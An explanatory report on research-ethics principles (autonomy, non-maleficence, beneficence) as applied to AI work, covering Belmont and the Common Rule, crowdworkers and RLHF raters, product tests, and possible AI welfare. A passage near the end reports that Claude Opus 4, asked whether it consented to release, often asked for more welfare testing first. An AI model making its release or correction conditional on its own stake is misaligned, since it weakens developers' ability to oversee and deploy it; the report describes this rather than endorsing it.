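# Autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence applied to artificial intelligence research

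## The three principles and how they reached AI

Principlism is an approach to applied ethics that reasons from a few general principles, makes them specific and weighs them case by case. It took shape in American medicine in the 1970s. Three of its principles are that doctors and researchers should respect the informed choices of each patient or research participant (respect for autonomy), do them no harm (non-maleficence) and do them good (beneficence). From about 2017, ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence applied these principles to the people who build, test and release AI systems.

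### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

Modern research rules go back to a criminal trial. From December 1946 to July 1947, American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 defendants, all but three of them physicians, for murderous medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judges convicted 16 and set out ten conditions for permissible experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) traces the Code to a difficulty during the trial. Defense lawyers pointed to American malaria experiments on prisoners, and the prosecution's first witness on medical ethics agreed that those were wrong too. The court then had to decide when a risky experiment on a person is permissible.

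The medical maxim "do no harm" was not enough to protect research subjects. Patients trust a doctor to act in their interest, but a doctor running an experiment follows a protocol to test a hypothesis, whether or not that is in the subject's interest. So the judges put the subject's voluntary consent first, called it "absolutely essential", and gave subjects a right to withdraw. Most of the other conditions bind the researcher. For instance, the results must be useful and impossible to get another way, and the risk must stay in proportion to the importance of the problem. According to Shuster, no nation had adopted the whole Code as law as of 1997, though its consent requirement had entered international human rights law.

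The Nuremberg Code did not stop the syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Public Health Service began in 1932 to record the natural course of syphilis in 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and gave them medical exams, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice, but the researchers did not offer it. The study went on until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972, 25 years after the Code. An advisory panel then found that its results were "disproportionately meager" compared with the known risks to the men.

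Congress responded with the National Research Act of July 1974. Health law scholars Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf recount in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* how the Act set up a national commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research on people. The commission started with seven principles and cut them to three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It submitted them in 1978 in the Belmont Report, named after the conference center where the members had met, and the government published the report in April 1979. Several codes of rules already existed, but the commissioners explained in the report, now online as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, that rules often fail to cover complex situations and sometimes conflict. They wrote that people need broader principles for writing and criticizing rules, though principles would not resolve every case beyond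 dispute either.

The Common Rule is the US federal regulation (45 CFR 46) that protects human research subjects. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), it revised its own regulations around 1980, basing them on the Belmont Report, and fourteen other departments and agencies joined it in adopting a uniform text in 1991, which gave the rule its name. The rule covers research that those agencies conduct or fund. In September 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS had given notice of a revision that would change what counts as undue influence on vulnerable subjects.

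Under the Common Rule, an ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, does much of the daily work. An IRB has at least five members and must approve research on people before it starts. It checks, among other things, that the researchers have kept risks low, will keep data confidential and have protected vulnerable subjects.

How closely a board reviews a study depends partly on whether the study exceeds minimal risk. Under HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a study stays within minimal risk if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A short questionnaire about sleep usually meets this standard, but a trial of a new cancer drug does not. Some kinds of minimal-risk research can get a faster review. When full disclosure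 would ruin a study's result, the commission would let researchers withhold facts about the study only if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal.

### What each principle asks

The commission was writing about research. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American ethicists it had consulted, worked out principles for medicine as a whole in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which was first published in 1979 and has gone through eight editions. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who carries the burdens. It has a large AI literature, mostly under the name of fairness, and this report covers the other three.

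Respect for autonomy is the duty to respect, and where needed support, people's own informed choices. The standard hospital case is a competent adult who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. The doctor may argue, and must make sure the patient understands that refusing could be fatal, but may not transfuse by force or deception. Supporting a choice includes explaining it clearly, because a patient given only a page of jargon can hardly make an informed one. The Belmont Report uses a broader heading, respect for persons, which adds protection for people whose capacity to choose is limited. Respecting choices and protecting people can conflict. In the report's example, prisoners should not lose the chance to volunteer for research, but prison may pressure them into volunteering for studies they would otherwise refuse.

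Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm or impose unjustified risk of it. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies breaches this duty even if the patient is unharmed, because imposing the risk carelessly was already wrong. The word "unjustified" matters because medicine routinely injures people, as surgery and chemotherapy do. Research makes the duty harder to keep. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. The commission pointed out that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may itself expose people to risk.

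Beneficence is the duty to help others and to weigh benefits against harms and costs. The commission meant an obligation, not charity, which the word suggests in ordinary speech. Investigators must plan each study for more benefit and less risk, and society at large must consider what research as a whole may bring in the longer term. The commission's example is research on childhood diseases, where the prospect of effective treatments can justify a study even if the children in it gain nothing themselves. The commission did not settle whether such a study is permissible when it carries more than minimal risk. Some people thought it was not, while others answered that a ban would rule out much research of great promise for children in the future.

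The Belmont Report includes non-maleficence within beneficence, listing "do not harm" beside the rule to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Grouping the two rules makes it natural to weigh harms and benefits together and ask whether the overall result is good. Beauchamp and Childress made non-maleficence a separate principle, so whoever causes a harm has to answer for it, and a benefit to somebody else does not automatically justify it. The two duties are also owed to different people. A doctor has a duty not to injure any stranger, but owes treatment mainly to patients.

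The gap is smaller than it first looks. The commission gave special weight to risks that fall on the subjects themselves, and it ruled out brutal treatment whatever the benefit. Beauchamp and Childress do not always put non-maleficence first, since a life-saving injection justifies the harm of a needle prick. It is also not always clear which of the two duties someone has broken. The Tuskegee researchers did not infect the men. If they had only failed to hand out penicillin, that would look like a failure of beneficence, and a defender could reply that researchers have no duty to treat everyone. But they had told the men that they were already under treatment, and the project deprived the men of an effective drug so as not to interrupt the study, which comes much closer to causing the harm. A company that knows of a dangerous flaw in a model it has released, and neither fixes it nor tells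 users, is in a somewhat similar position.

All these duties are prima facie, a term that Beauchamp and Childress took from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty holds unless another duty outweighs it in a particular case. For example, if a patient with infectious tuberculosis refuses to stay away from other people, respect for autonomy favors letting the patient go home despite the danger to others. If that danger is serious enough, health authorities may impose isolation, but respect for autonomy still requires them to give the patient an explanation and use the mildest restriction that will work.

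Beauchamp and Childress use the term "balancing" for deciding which principle prevails in such a conflict, and they set conditions on it so that the decision is not mere preference. They pair it with specification, which means turning a general principle into a rule about who must do what, when and to whom. For example, "Ask about allergies before you prescribe" is a specification of non-maleficence. Critics of the Belmont Report complain that the commission neither ranked its principles nor explained how to apply them when they conflict, as Rothstein and Wolf note in their essay for The Hastings Center.

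### How the principles entered AI ethics

Public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). Their overlap with medical ethics was partly deliberate. In 2018 AI4People, a European expert group under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposed a framework for AI modelled on the four principles of bioethics. A year later Floridi and Josh Cowls set out the reasoning in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They found 47 principles, with much repetition, in six prominent documents and condensed them into beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and one addition, explicability.

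*Seen but overlooked* (Giersberg, 2026) summarizes what each principle came to cover. Beneficence included human well-being, dignity and environmental sustainability. Non-maleficence included privacy, security and "capability caution", which is roughly the advice not to assume an upper limit on what AI may become able to do. Autonomy meant that humans keep the power to decide and can always take back a decision they have handed to a machine. Explicability concerned whether people can understand how a system works and whether they know who is responsible for it. Floridi and Cowls treated it as an enabling principle, reasoning that nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm without some idea of how it works.

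In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted the values mentioned in 84 documents. Non-maleficence appeared in 60 of them, beneficence in 41, and freedom or autonomy in 34. Transparency, which is not one of the four principles of bioethics, appeared most often, in 73. Frequent mention is weak evidence of agreement, and Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed substantially over what the values meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

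Also in 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The December 2018 draft had included beneficence, but the final version dropped it as a separate principle. All these documents predate the general-purpose chatbots that the public began to use in late 2022 and are best read as history.

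Some of the meanings had shifted by then. In medicine, autonomy is personal and protects a patient from a doctor who presumes to know best. Porter and colleagues point out that AI ethics is about human autonomy as software becomes more autonomous. A hospital could respect autonomy in the AI sense but violate it in the medical sense, for example by having a doctor approve every AI recommendation without telling patients that a machine was involved.

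It also became less clear who owes the duty. The Belmont commission addressed investigators and their institutions. Porter and colleagues say that the use of a system should benefit the people it affects and should not cause them unjustified harm, but their restatement leaves open who must bring this about. Their remedy is an "assurance case", a structured argument in which developers or operators back each claim about a particular system with evidence, as safety engineers do for aircraft.

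Loose wording invites what Giersberg calls "ethics shopping," in which an organization picks the guidelines that already fit what it does. Brent Mittelstadt objected in 2019 that AI development lacks the professional structures that make principles work in medicine. In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) argues that ethicists who treat AI as new moral ground encourage developers to ignore norms that already govern a field. Mussgnug's examples include companies that offer something close to therapy through mental health chatbots and then share what users tell the chatbot with advertisers, despite old and well-known norms of confidentiality in mental health care.

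The philosopher Hallvard Fossheim takes a compatible view of research ethics, arguing in *Artificial intelligence* that AI calls for no new principles, only fresh thought about how to apply the established ones. That is persuasive for a study that resembles a medical or psychological one, but less obviously right for other kinds of AI research.

### Three things called "AI research"

The Belmont commission distinguished research from practice by purpose. Practice aims solely at the well-being of a particular patient or client and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. The commission held that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. "AI research" can mean running studies with people, building and testing models, or releasing models to the public, and the commission's distinction fits some of these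 activities better than others.

AI studies with human volunteers are a familiar case for the three principles. Researchers might recruit people to talk with a chatbot every day for a month and measure whether they grow lonelier or change their political views. Such a study has subjects, a protocol and a consent form, and the principles apply to it much as they would in a psychology laboratory.

People in the field usually use "research" to mean building and testing models. Engineers train a model on a very large amount of text, then test whether it can write working malware or help a novice culture a pathogen. They test hypotheses and often publish general findings, so the work looks like research in the commission's sense. But it may involve no one a review board would recognize as a subject. Anyone at risk is likely to be elsewhere and unaware of the experiment.

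Release means making a model available to the public, either as a product or as a file that anyone can download. It resembles research in that developers learn much from what users do and change their models in response, but their stated purpose is to serve customers. It is also not practice in the medical sense, because no clinician has chosen the model for the good of a particular person. The commission advised doctors to study radically new medical procedures in formal research at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. It declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical research, and it left the matter to a successor body.

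## Who counts as a research subject in AI work

Many people contribute to an AI system without volunteering for a study. Some label data for its developers, some wrote posts that ended up in its training data, and some use it after release. In the United States, whether research rules protect them depends mainly on how the Common Rule defines "research" and "human subject".

### The legal definition

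*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An engineer who notices users asking a chatbot for legal advice is not doing research, because the observation is not systematic. The words "designed to" make the investigation's purpose decisive, so a product test does not become research merely because it turns up something interesting. Knowledge is generalizable if it should hold beyond the people and setting in the study. An organization cannot avoid the definition by calling its project something else, since under the rule even service programs may include research. The rule excludes a few activities, such as journalism and disease surveillance by public health authorities.

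A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information during research. One part of the definition applies when the investigator gets the information by intervening or interacting with the person and then uses, studies or analyzes it. Changing someone's surroundings for research is an intervention, and any communication with them is an interaction.

The other part, the privacy clause, requires no contact with the person. It applies when an investigator obtains, uses, analyzes or generates identifiable private information. Information is private if it concerns behavior that the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. Because how readily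 someone can be identified depends on technology, federal agencies must reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification.

Much of the difficulty in deciding who counts as a research subject in AI work comes from the word "about" in the definition of a human subject. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) point out in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that the study as a whole need not aim to learn about any particular person. A trial that measures blood pressure aims at a general conclusion about a treatment, but each reading is information about one patient, which makes that patient a subject.

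The Common Rule binds research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. Virtually all American academic institutions also apply it to their other research with people, according to *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023). A company that funds its own research and has not committed to following the rule is usually not bound by it, even if its study closely resembles a university's. State and foreign laws may add protections, which the rule leaves in place. Some companies have also set up their own review, as Microsoft Research did in 2013 and Google DeepMind in 2019, but the rule does not require them to keep it. A person can therefore meet the definition of a research subject and still not be protected by the rule, because it does not bind whoever is running the study.

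### Volunteers and paid annotators

A volunteer in an experiment on people and AI is plainly a subject. In McKee's example, researchers paired 114 online participants with various AI agents to find out which training algorithms produced better collaborators. Although the researchers wanted to learn about the agents, they assigned people to agents and analyzed the results, which satisfies the interaction clause. The definition does not require people to agree to take part, so the Reddit users on whom University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI-written arguments would also meet it.

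Paid annotators are harder to classify. Developers hire them, often through online crowdwork platforms, to mark the nouns in a sentence or say whether a film review is positive. Researchers interact with these workers and use what they produce, but ethics review boards disagree about whether that makes every annotator a research subject. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Loyola University that counts any project as human subjects research if it gathers data by interacting with participants and publishes the data. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things or policies, such as the cafeteria menu, may not count.

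Kaushik and colleagues side with the narrower reading. They argue that how we classify a task should depend on the task and not on who performs it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and some have done the same jobs that other teams gave to crowdworkers, so researchers and crowdworkers must have the same status. That could still mean both are subjects, but Kaushik and colleagues reject this for three reasons. Nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves. The labels come from the worker but are about the text. And if supplying information to a study were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd.

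An annotator who only labels data is not a research subject, but becomes one when researchers study the annotators themselves. In one experiment, a group of crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each, while another group earned a further 15 cents for every question that fooled a model. The researchers analyzed how the arrangement affected what people wrote. Both groups were subjects, although the work might have seemed to them like an ordinary writing job.

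Two papers from 2026 conclude that their annotation work didn't need board approval, but only one gives a good reason. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) says that its annotators rated the wording of synthetic policies and the clarity of test items, and that no personal data was collected from them. This reason addresses the definition of a research subject. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) instead calls its annotation "innocuous", which has no bearing on whether the annotators are subjects. Harmlessness may qualify a study for an exemption, for instance when adults agree in advance to a benign task and the researchers record no identities. But as Kaushik and colleagues read the rule, only a board can certify an exemption, so researchers at an institution bound by the rule may not grant themselves one.

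The narrow reading excludes annotators, even though annotation can hurt people. Some researchers, for example, have paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into producing offensive replies. McKee argues that counting annotators as participants would bring oversight that could prevent needless harm. Kaushik and colleagues reply that employment and workplace safety law should protect them instead. They seem right about the definition, but their remedy relies on labor protections that crowdworkers may not have. McKee cites a study in which the median worker on a popular platform earned about $2 an hour.

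Contracts can fill part of the gap. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human judgements on AI responses, worked for two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. The vendors completed an ethical review before collection began and obtained consent to use the data for training. Translated also pays at least the local minimum wage and lets annotators appeal against bad ratings. The weakness is that the vendors were responsible for the ethical review of work they were selling.

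### The loophole in the interaction clause

The narrow reading also opens a loophole, which Kaushik and colleagues define as a way for researchers to avoid oversight without changing what they do to participants. For example, one team could pay crowdworkers to write questions, train a model on them and publish the dataset with an anonymous code for each worker. Because this team does not analyze the workers, it may not need review. A second team could then download the dataset and use the codes to study the workers. It may not need review either, because it has not interacted with anyone and holds no identifiable information. If one team had done both, a review board would have checked how it treated the workers.

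Using existing datasets, Geva and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on questions written by some workers did not generalize well to questions written by others. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. Anonymous codes protect workers against some misuse of the results, but not against low pay or distressing tasks during data collection.

Kaushik and colleagues would add "releases" to the interaction clause, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. The team that collects and publishes a dataset that could be used to answer questions about its workers would then need approval, but later users would not, as long as they did not try to re-identify anyone.

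The amendment would not stop a single team from splitting its own project into two protocols and keeping the data private in between. To prevent this, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review related studies together. This is difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions only after they have the data. The proposal would at least make researchers talk to the board at the start and again when their questions change.

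### Workers who give their own views

Developers also pay people to say which of a model's answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train the model to give answers that people rate highly. If the project is research, a worker who gives personal preferences is usually a research subject. The symmetry argument fails here because a researcher who could mark the nouns in a worker's place cannot supply the worker's own opinion of an answer about abortion.

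Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, treated their raters as research subjects. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about topics that included values and controversies. Participants described their backgrounds and beliefs, then rated the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without guidelines on what a good answer was. The researchers linked the ratings to participants' profiles under pseudonyms. An ethics board approved the study in advance, and participants gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour.

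Commercial preference work is often closer to labeling. If a company gives its raters a long rulebook and asks which answer follows it better, the raters are applying the company's standard. Many projects also ask for the raters' own opinions, so a review board would have to look at the instructions and at what the researchers plan to do with the answers.

Raters are still research subjects even if their ratings do not express real views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot from the wording of the question. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem for training, but an unstable answer is still information about how a person responds, and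 a study that sorts annotators by their consistency is about the annotators.

### What researchers report, and what McKee recommends

McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to screen 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021–2022) and AAAI (2021–2023). The model identified 838 papers (8.8%) whose researchers had collected new data from people. Most of these did not mention basic ethical safeguards.

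| Share of papers with human participants that report | NeurIPS | AAAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethical review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Informed consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

These figures measure what researchers reported, and some may have obtained consent without reporting it. McKee checked only a sample of the model's judgements. The count also includes annotators, some of whom are not subjects under the narrow reading. Even so, reporting such safeguards is standard in psychology, and failures to report them seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

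*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for about 90% of tasks, but for only 19% did they report whether annotators were trained, and they often left out pay. Reporting improved over the period, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate jump after the field's main conferences introduced a responsible-research checklist in 2022. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets.

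McKee's guidelines are based on autonomy, beneficence, justice and accountability. McKee adds accountability because companies do so much of the research and may have commercial reasons to use methods that are bad for participants. The guidelines define a participant as a living person who contributes information to researchers. The information doesn't have to be about that person, so an annotator qualifies.

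Before a study, researchers should have it reviewed by people with no stake in the results, including community representatives, and ask colleagues for informal criticism. They should avoid deception where they can, and if they must deceive, tell participants the truth as soon as data collection ends. During the study they should obtain informed consent, keep risks low and stay available to answer questions. McKee favors paying participants by the hour at a living wage. Participants who withdraw early should be paid for the time they spent.

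Some of the advice concerns problems that are worse in companies. Employees may feel unable to refuse when colleagues invite them to join a study. Confidentiality agreements may frighten participants out of reporting harm, even when the terms allow it. After a study, researchers should publish how they recruited and paid participants, how long the study took and which body reviewed it. All of this advice is voluntary, but following most of it takes little effort. A conference could require much of it as a condition of publication, as many psychology journals do.

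### Public posts, product tests and simulated people

A person whose public posts are in training data is normally not a research subject. The developer has not interacted with that person, so only the privacy clause could apply, and a post on an open forum is not private. The answer may differ for a leaked medical file or a message from a closed support group, or if researchers use a model to infer from public posts that a named author is depressed. The privacy clause covers information that an investigator "generates", but it is unclear whether an inference from public facts counts as private information.

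Many authors still object to developers training AI on their public posts. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe how Reddit moderators made more than 8,000 forums private to protest the company's dealings with AI firms. The researchers interviewed 12 people who influence AI indirectly, and one type they identify is the "reluctant data contributor". They argue that broad terms of service cannot produce real consent. An ethics review board approved their own study, and each interviewee signed a consent form and received $25. The rules thus protected people during an hour-long interview about their part in AI, but they give authors no say when a developer trains a model on years of their public posts.

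The user of a product may also be in an experiment. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. Suppose it gives half of its users a warmer chatbot and measures how long they stay. This is an intervention that yields information about living individuals, so the users are human subjects if the test counts as research. It counts if the company wants to learn how warmth affects loneliness in general, but not if it only wants to choose a version to sell. Even when the test is research, a privately funded company has no duty under the Common Rule.

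In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment in which they had altered the emotional tone of users' news feeds to see whether moods spread through a social network. They argued that users had consented by accepting a data policy that mentioned "research". Whether or not that consent was adequate, the experiment was research, because they were seeking generalizable knowledge about how emotions spread and published their results in a scientific journal.

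McKee offers two replies to companies that say their tests are not generalizable. The first is that generalizability is a poor criterion for research, since scientists sometimes want only to understand a process or to show that certain conditions are enough to produce an effect. This is a good reason to change the definition of research, but it does not show that a routine A/B test meets the current one. The second, weaker reply is that AI companies profess aims much broader than improving products, such as safe AI that benefits humanity, but having such aims does not make a comparison of two button colors scientific research.

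A simulated person is not a research subject, because a simulation is not a living individual, but the real person whom the model imitates may be one. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, Diego, whose clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use. His therapist tests possible interventions on the model before trying them on him. If researchers did this in a study, Diego would be a subject under the privacy clause because they would be using his identifiable private records. The model's predictions about how he might react to shame or family pressure would arguably also be new private information about him.

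If the clinic models Diego purely to treat him, this is medical practice and the research rules do not apply. Bonagiri and colleagues think the harm can begin before anyone makes a decision, once staff trust the model's account of Diego over his own. For example, he might say that involving his family would be harmful while the model predicts it would help. Bonagiri and colleagues want high-risk systems of this kind to have independent review, limits on reuse by bodies such as insurers, and a way for the person to contest the model.

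The rule is harder to apply to other simulations, such as a chatbot that imitates a dead parent or a model of a typical voter, because neither represents a particular living person. *PRISM-X* (2026) reuses the data of Kirk and colleagues' participants in experiments with both human and simulated users. A simulated user built from a pseudonymous profile would fall outside the privacy clause if the researchers could not readily find out whose profile it was.

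### Is releasing a model research?

The Belmont commission distinguished research from practice by purpose. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model" because it treats the two as separate kinds of activity. The commission acknowledged that the two can occur together, as when doctors evaluate a therapy while giving it. It also said that a departure from standard treatment is not research merely because it is new.

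AI developers often release a model partly to learn from its use. They may give it to a small group first, record what goes wrong, adjust the model and widen access. Under the wording of the rule, there is a fairly strong case that this is research. The process is systematic, and the definition includes "testing, and evaluation". Developers publish some of what they learn about misuse and apply it to later models. The rule covers research inside a service program, and the commission wanted review whenever an activity had any element of research. The exclusion for surveillance extends to injuries from consumer products, but it applies only to work that a public health authority conducts or authorizes, so a developer cannot rely on it.

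One argument against counting AI users as research subjects is that almost every business learns from its customers. A carmaker studies warranty claims and changes the next model, and nobody calls its drivers research subjects. If an intention to learn were enough, ethics boards would have to approve much of ordinary commerce. AI developers also learn mostly about their own products. And users usually want the product for their own purposes, whereas a research subject typically takes part in a procedure that exists for the study.

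The better view is that a release may contain research without being research as a whole. The carmaker comparison works for error reports and bug fixes. It fails when a developer assigns users to different conditions, or analyzes their conversations to answer a question about people in general, because the developer is then doing what a psychologist would do. Those users are subjects of that study. If a developer says it must release a model now because there is no other way to discover the dangers, discovery is a main purpose of the release, and the comparison with an early drug trial is hard to reject.

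Classifying a model's release as research would protect only some of the people at risk. Users would count as research subjects, but a person whom a user defrauds with the model's help would not, because the developer obtains no information about that person.

### AI systems that might have interests

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual, so no AI system can be one. Whether AI systems should count ethically is a harder question, because a system that could suffer would have interests of its own. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) see little reason to believe that any existing system is conscious, but they note that several theories of consciousness imply that developers could soon build one that is. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers estimated at least a 25% chance of successors to language models being conscious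 within a decade. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness requires life, which would mean that conventional computers cannot be conscious.

Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for any organization doing advanced AI research, since such an organization might create a conscious system by accident.

- Research on AI consciousness should give priority to preventing mistreatment and to understanding the risks and benefits.
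- Organizations should try to build conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims and they have effective ways to minimize suffering.
- They should proceed gradually, with safety protocols and outside experts, so that they do not create a much richer mind than they realize.
- They should share what they learn, but hold back details that would let irresponsible people build systems and mistreat them.
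- They should not make overconfident statements, whether they are promising a conscious machine or dismissing the possibility. Training a chatbot to insist that it could not possibly be conscious would breach this principle.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on such research. Butlin and Lappas reject it because developers might then produce conscious systems without knowing how to recognize them. Their objection is reasonable as long as commercial development continues anyway, but it would be much weaker if governments also stopped the commercial work.

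Research ethics offers two models for experiments on AI systems. Human subjects normally have to consent. For animals, researchers follow the "three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less harm. Butlin and Lappas leave open which model fits and whether an AI system could consent.

There is good reason to doubt that an AI model could give meaningful consent. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so a model that agrees to an experiment may only be showing that the training worked. They could also train it to refuse, and the refusal would prove just as little. A prisoner under pressure at least had wishes before the pressure began. Butlin and Lappas ask whether training resembles brainwashing or the education of a child, but note that neither comparison is exact, because the system would not exist without training. Until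 someone finds a way to tell a model's interests from its trained answers, the rules for animal research are the safer guide, since they limit harm without relying on what the subject says.

The report that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included a welfare assessment, in which researchers tested which tasks the model preferred and looked for signs of distress. They found a strong aversion to harmful tasks. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, interviewed the same model and found it highly suggestible, since it would claim to have experiences or to lack them depending on how the interviewer put the question. When asked whether it consented to release, it often asked for more welfare testing first. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, again included welfare interviews with the model.

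In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a conversation in its chat application when a user remained abusive after repeated attempts to redirect them. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status and described the feature as a precaution with few drawbacks. It told the models not to end a conversation when a user might be in danger of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat at once, so the feature causes little inconvenience. It does not give the model a say in its training or release.

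## Autonomy as informed consent

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary permission, given with an understanding of what is proposed. Ethicists often divide it into five elements: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorization. A patient who hears a full explanation in a language they don't speak has received disclosure without understanding it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) uses a shorter list of capacity, adequate information and voluntary choice. Separating disclosure from understanding is useful for AI because developers disclose a great deal that almost nobody reads.

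Consent also has to last. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell subjects that they may stop taking part at any time without penalty.

### The five elements tested on AI

Developers can't easily check whether users are competent to consent. A doctor explaining an operation can notice that the patient is confused, and researchers who recruit volunteers can screen them. A chatbot company may not know whether the person who clicked "I agree" is ten years old or in the middle of a manic episode.

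Disclosure is difficult because the developer may not know the facts either. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who records speech for audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could use an imitation of the actor's voice to deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. No consent form could list everything such a model might produce, and Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that informed consent becomes impossible.

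That conclusion is too strong. Medicine already handles unforeseeable uses, such as when patients give blood to a biobank for studies that nobody has designed yet. The Common Rule lets them give "broad consent" based on a description of the types of research that may be done, rather than of each study. A developer could likewise promise to use the actor's voice only for narration, which the actor can understand and hold the developer to. But a developer can't keep such a promise if it publishes its model as a file anyone can modify. It should say plainly that it will have no control over later uses, and many people may refuse.

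Other facts are easy to disclose. McKee points out that many people may not want to support the development of new AI systems at all, so researchers should tell participants that they are contributing to it. McKee also asks when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them. A translator deciding whether to correct machine translations for pay would surely want to know that the model might replace them.

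Accepting terms of service is very weak evidence that a person understands them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed clauses that, among other things, promised the company their first-born child. Researchers can test understanding by asking volunteers to explain the study back to them. A company could do the same before experimenting on its users, though some would drop out.

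A choice may be informed and still not free. If a university accepts essays only through an AI tutor, a student who rejects the tutor's terms fails the course. A university may require a tool, as it requires a textbook, but it shouldn't treat a student's acceptance of the terms as consent to anything more, such as letting the developer train on the essays or experiment on the student. Students can choose freely about these additional uses only if they can decline them and still use the tool, or hand in their work some other way without losing marks. The same applies to an employee whose manager has bought an AI tool for work.

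Authorization is the act of giving permission. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires "a clear affirmative act" for consent, so silence is not enough. It also requires separate consent for each purpose. People can authorize only what is theirs to give. If a user pastes a friend's message into a chatbot without asking, neither the user nor the company has the friend's permission.

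### Consent for training data

Most people whose writing or pictures end up in training data never deal with the developer, so there is no routine occasion to ask for their consent. The developer can ask first (opt-in), use the data unless somebody objects (opt-out), or use it regardless of objections.

Pistilli and Trevelin describe how Clearview AI collected billions of photos from social media and other websites without telling the people in them or asking for their consent, then built a facial recognition tool that police forces adopted. Because the tool exists to find particular people, it is a poor defence to say that the photos were public and that one post among billions hardly affects the model. That defence is fair when the scraped post is something like a recipe.

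Public posts can also be sensitive. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that a team led by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University retracted a paper after complaints and apologized to the community for the distress. But the paper had stated that the study had ethical approval. A 2021 review found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned ethics approval.

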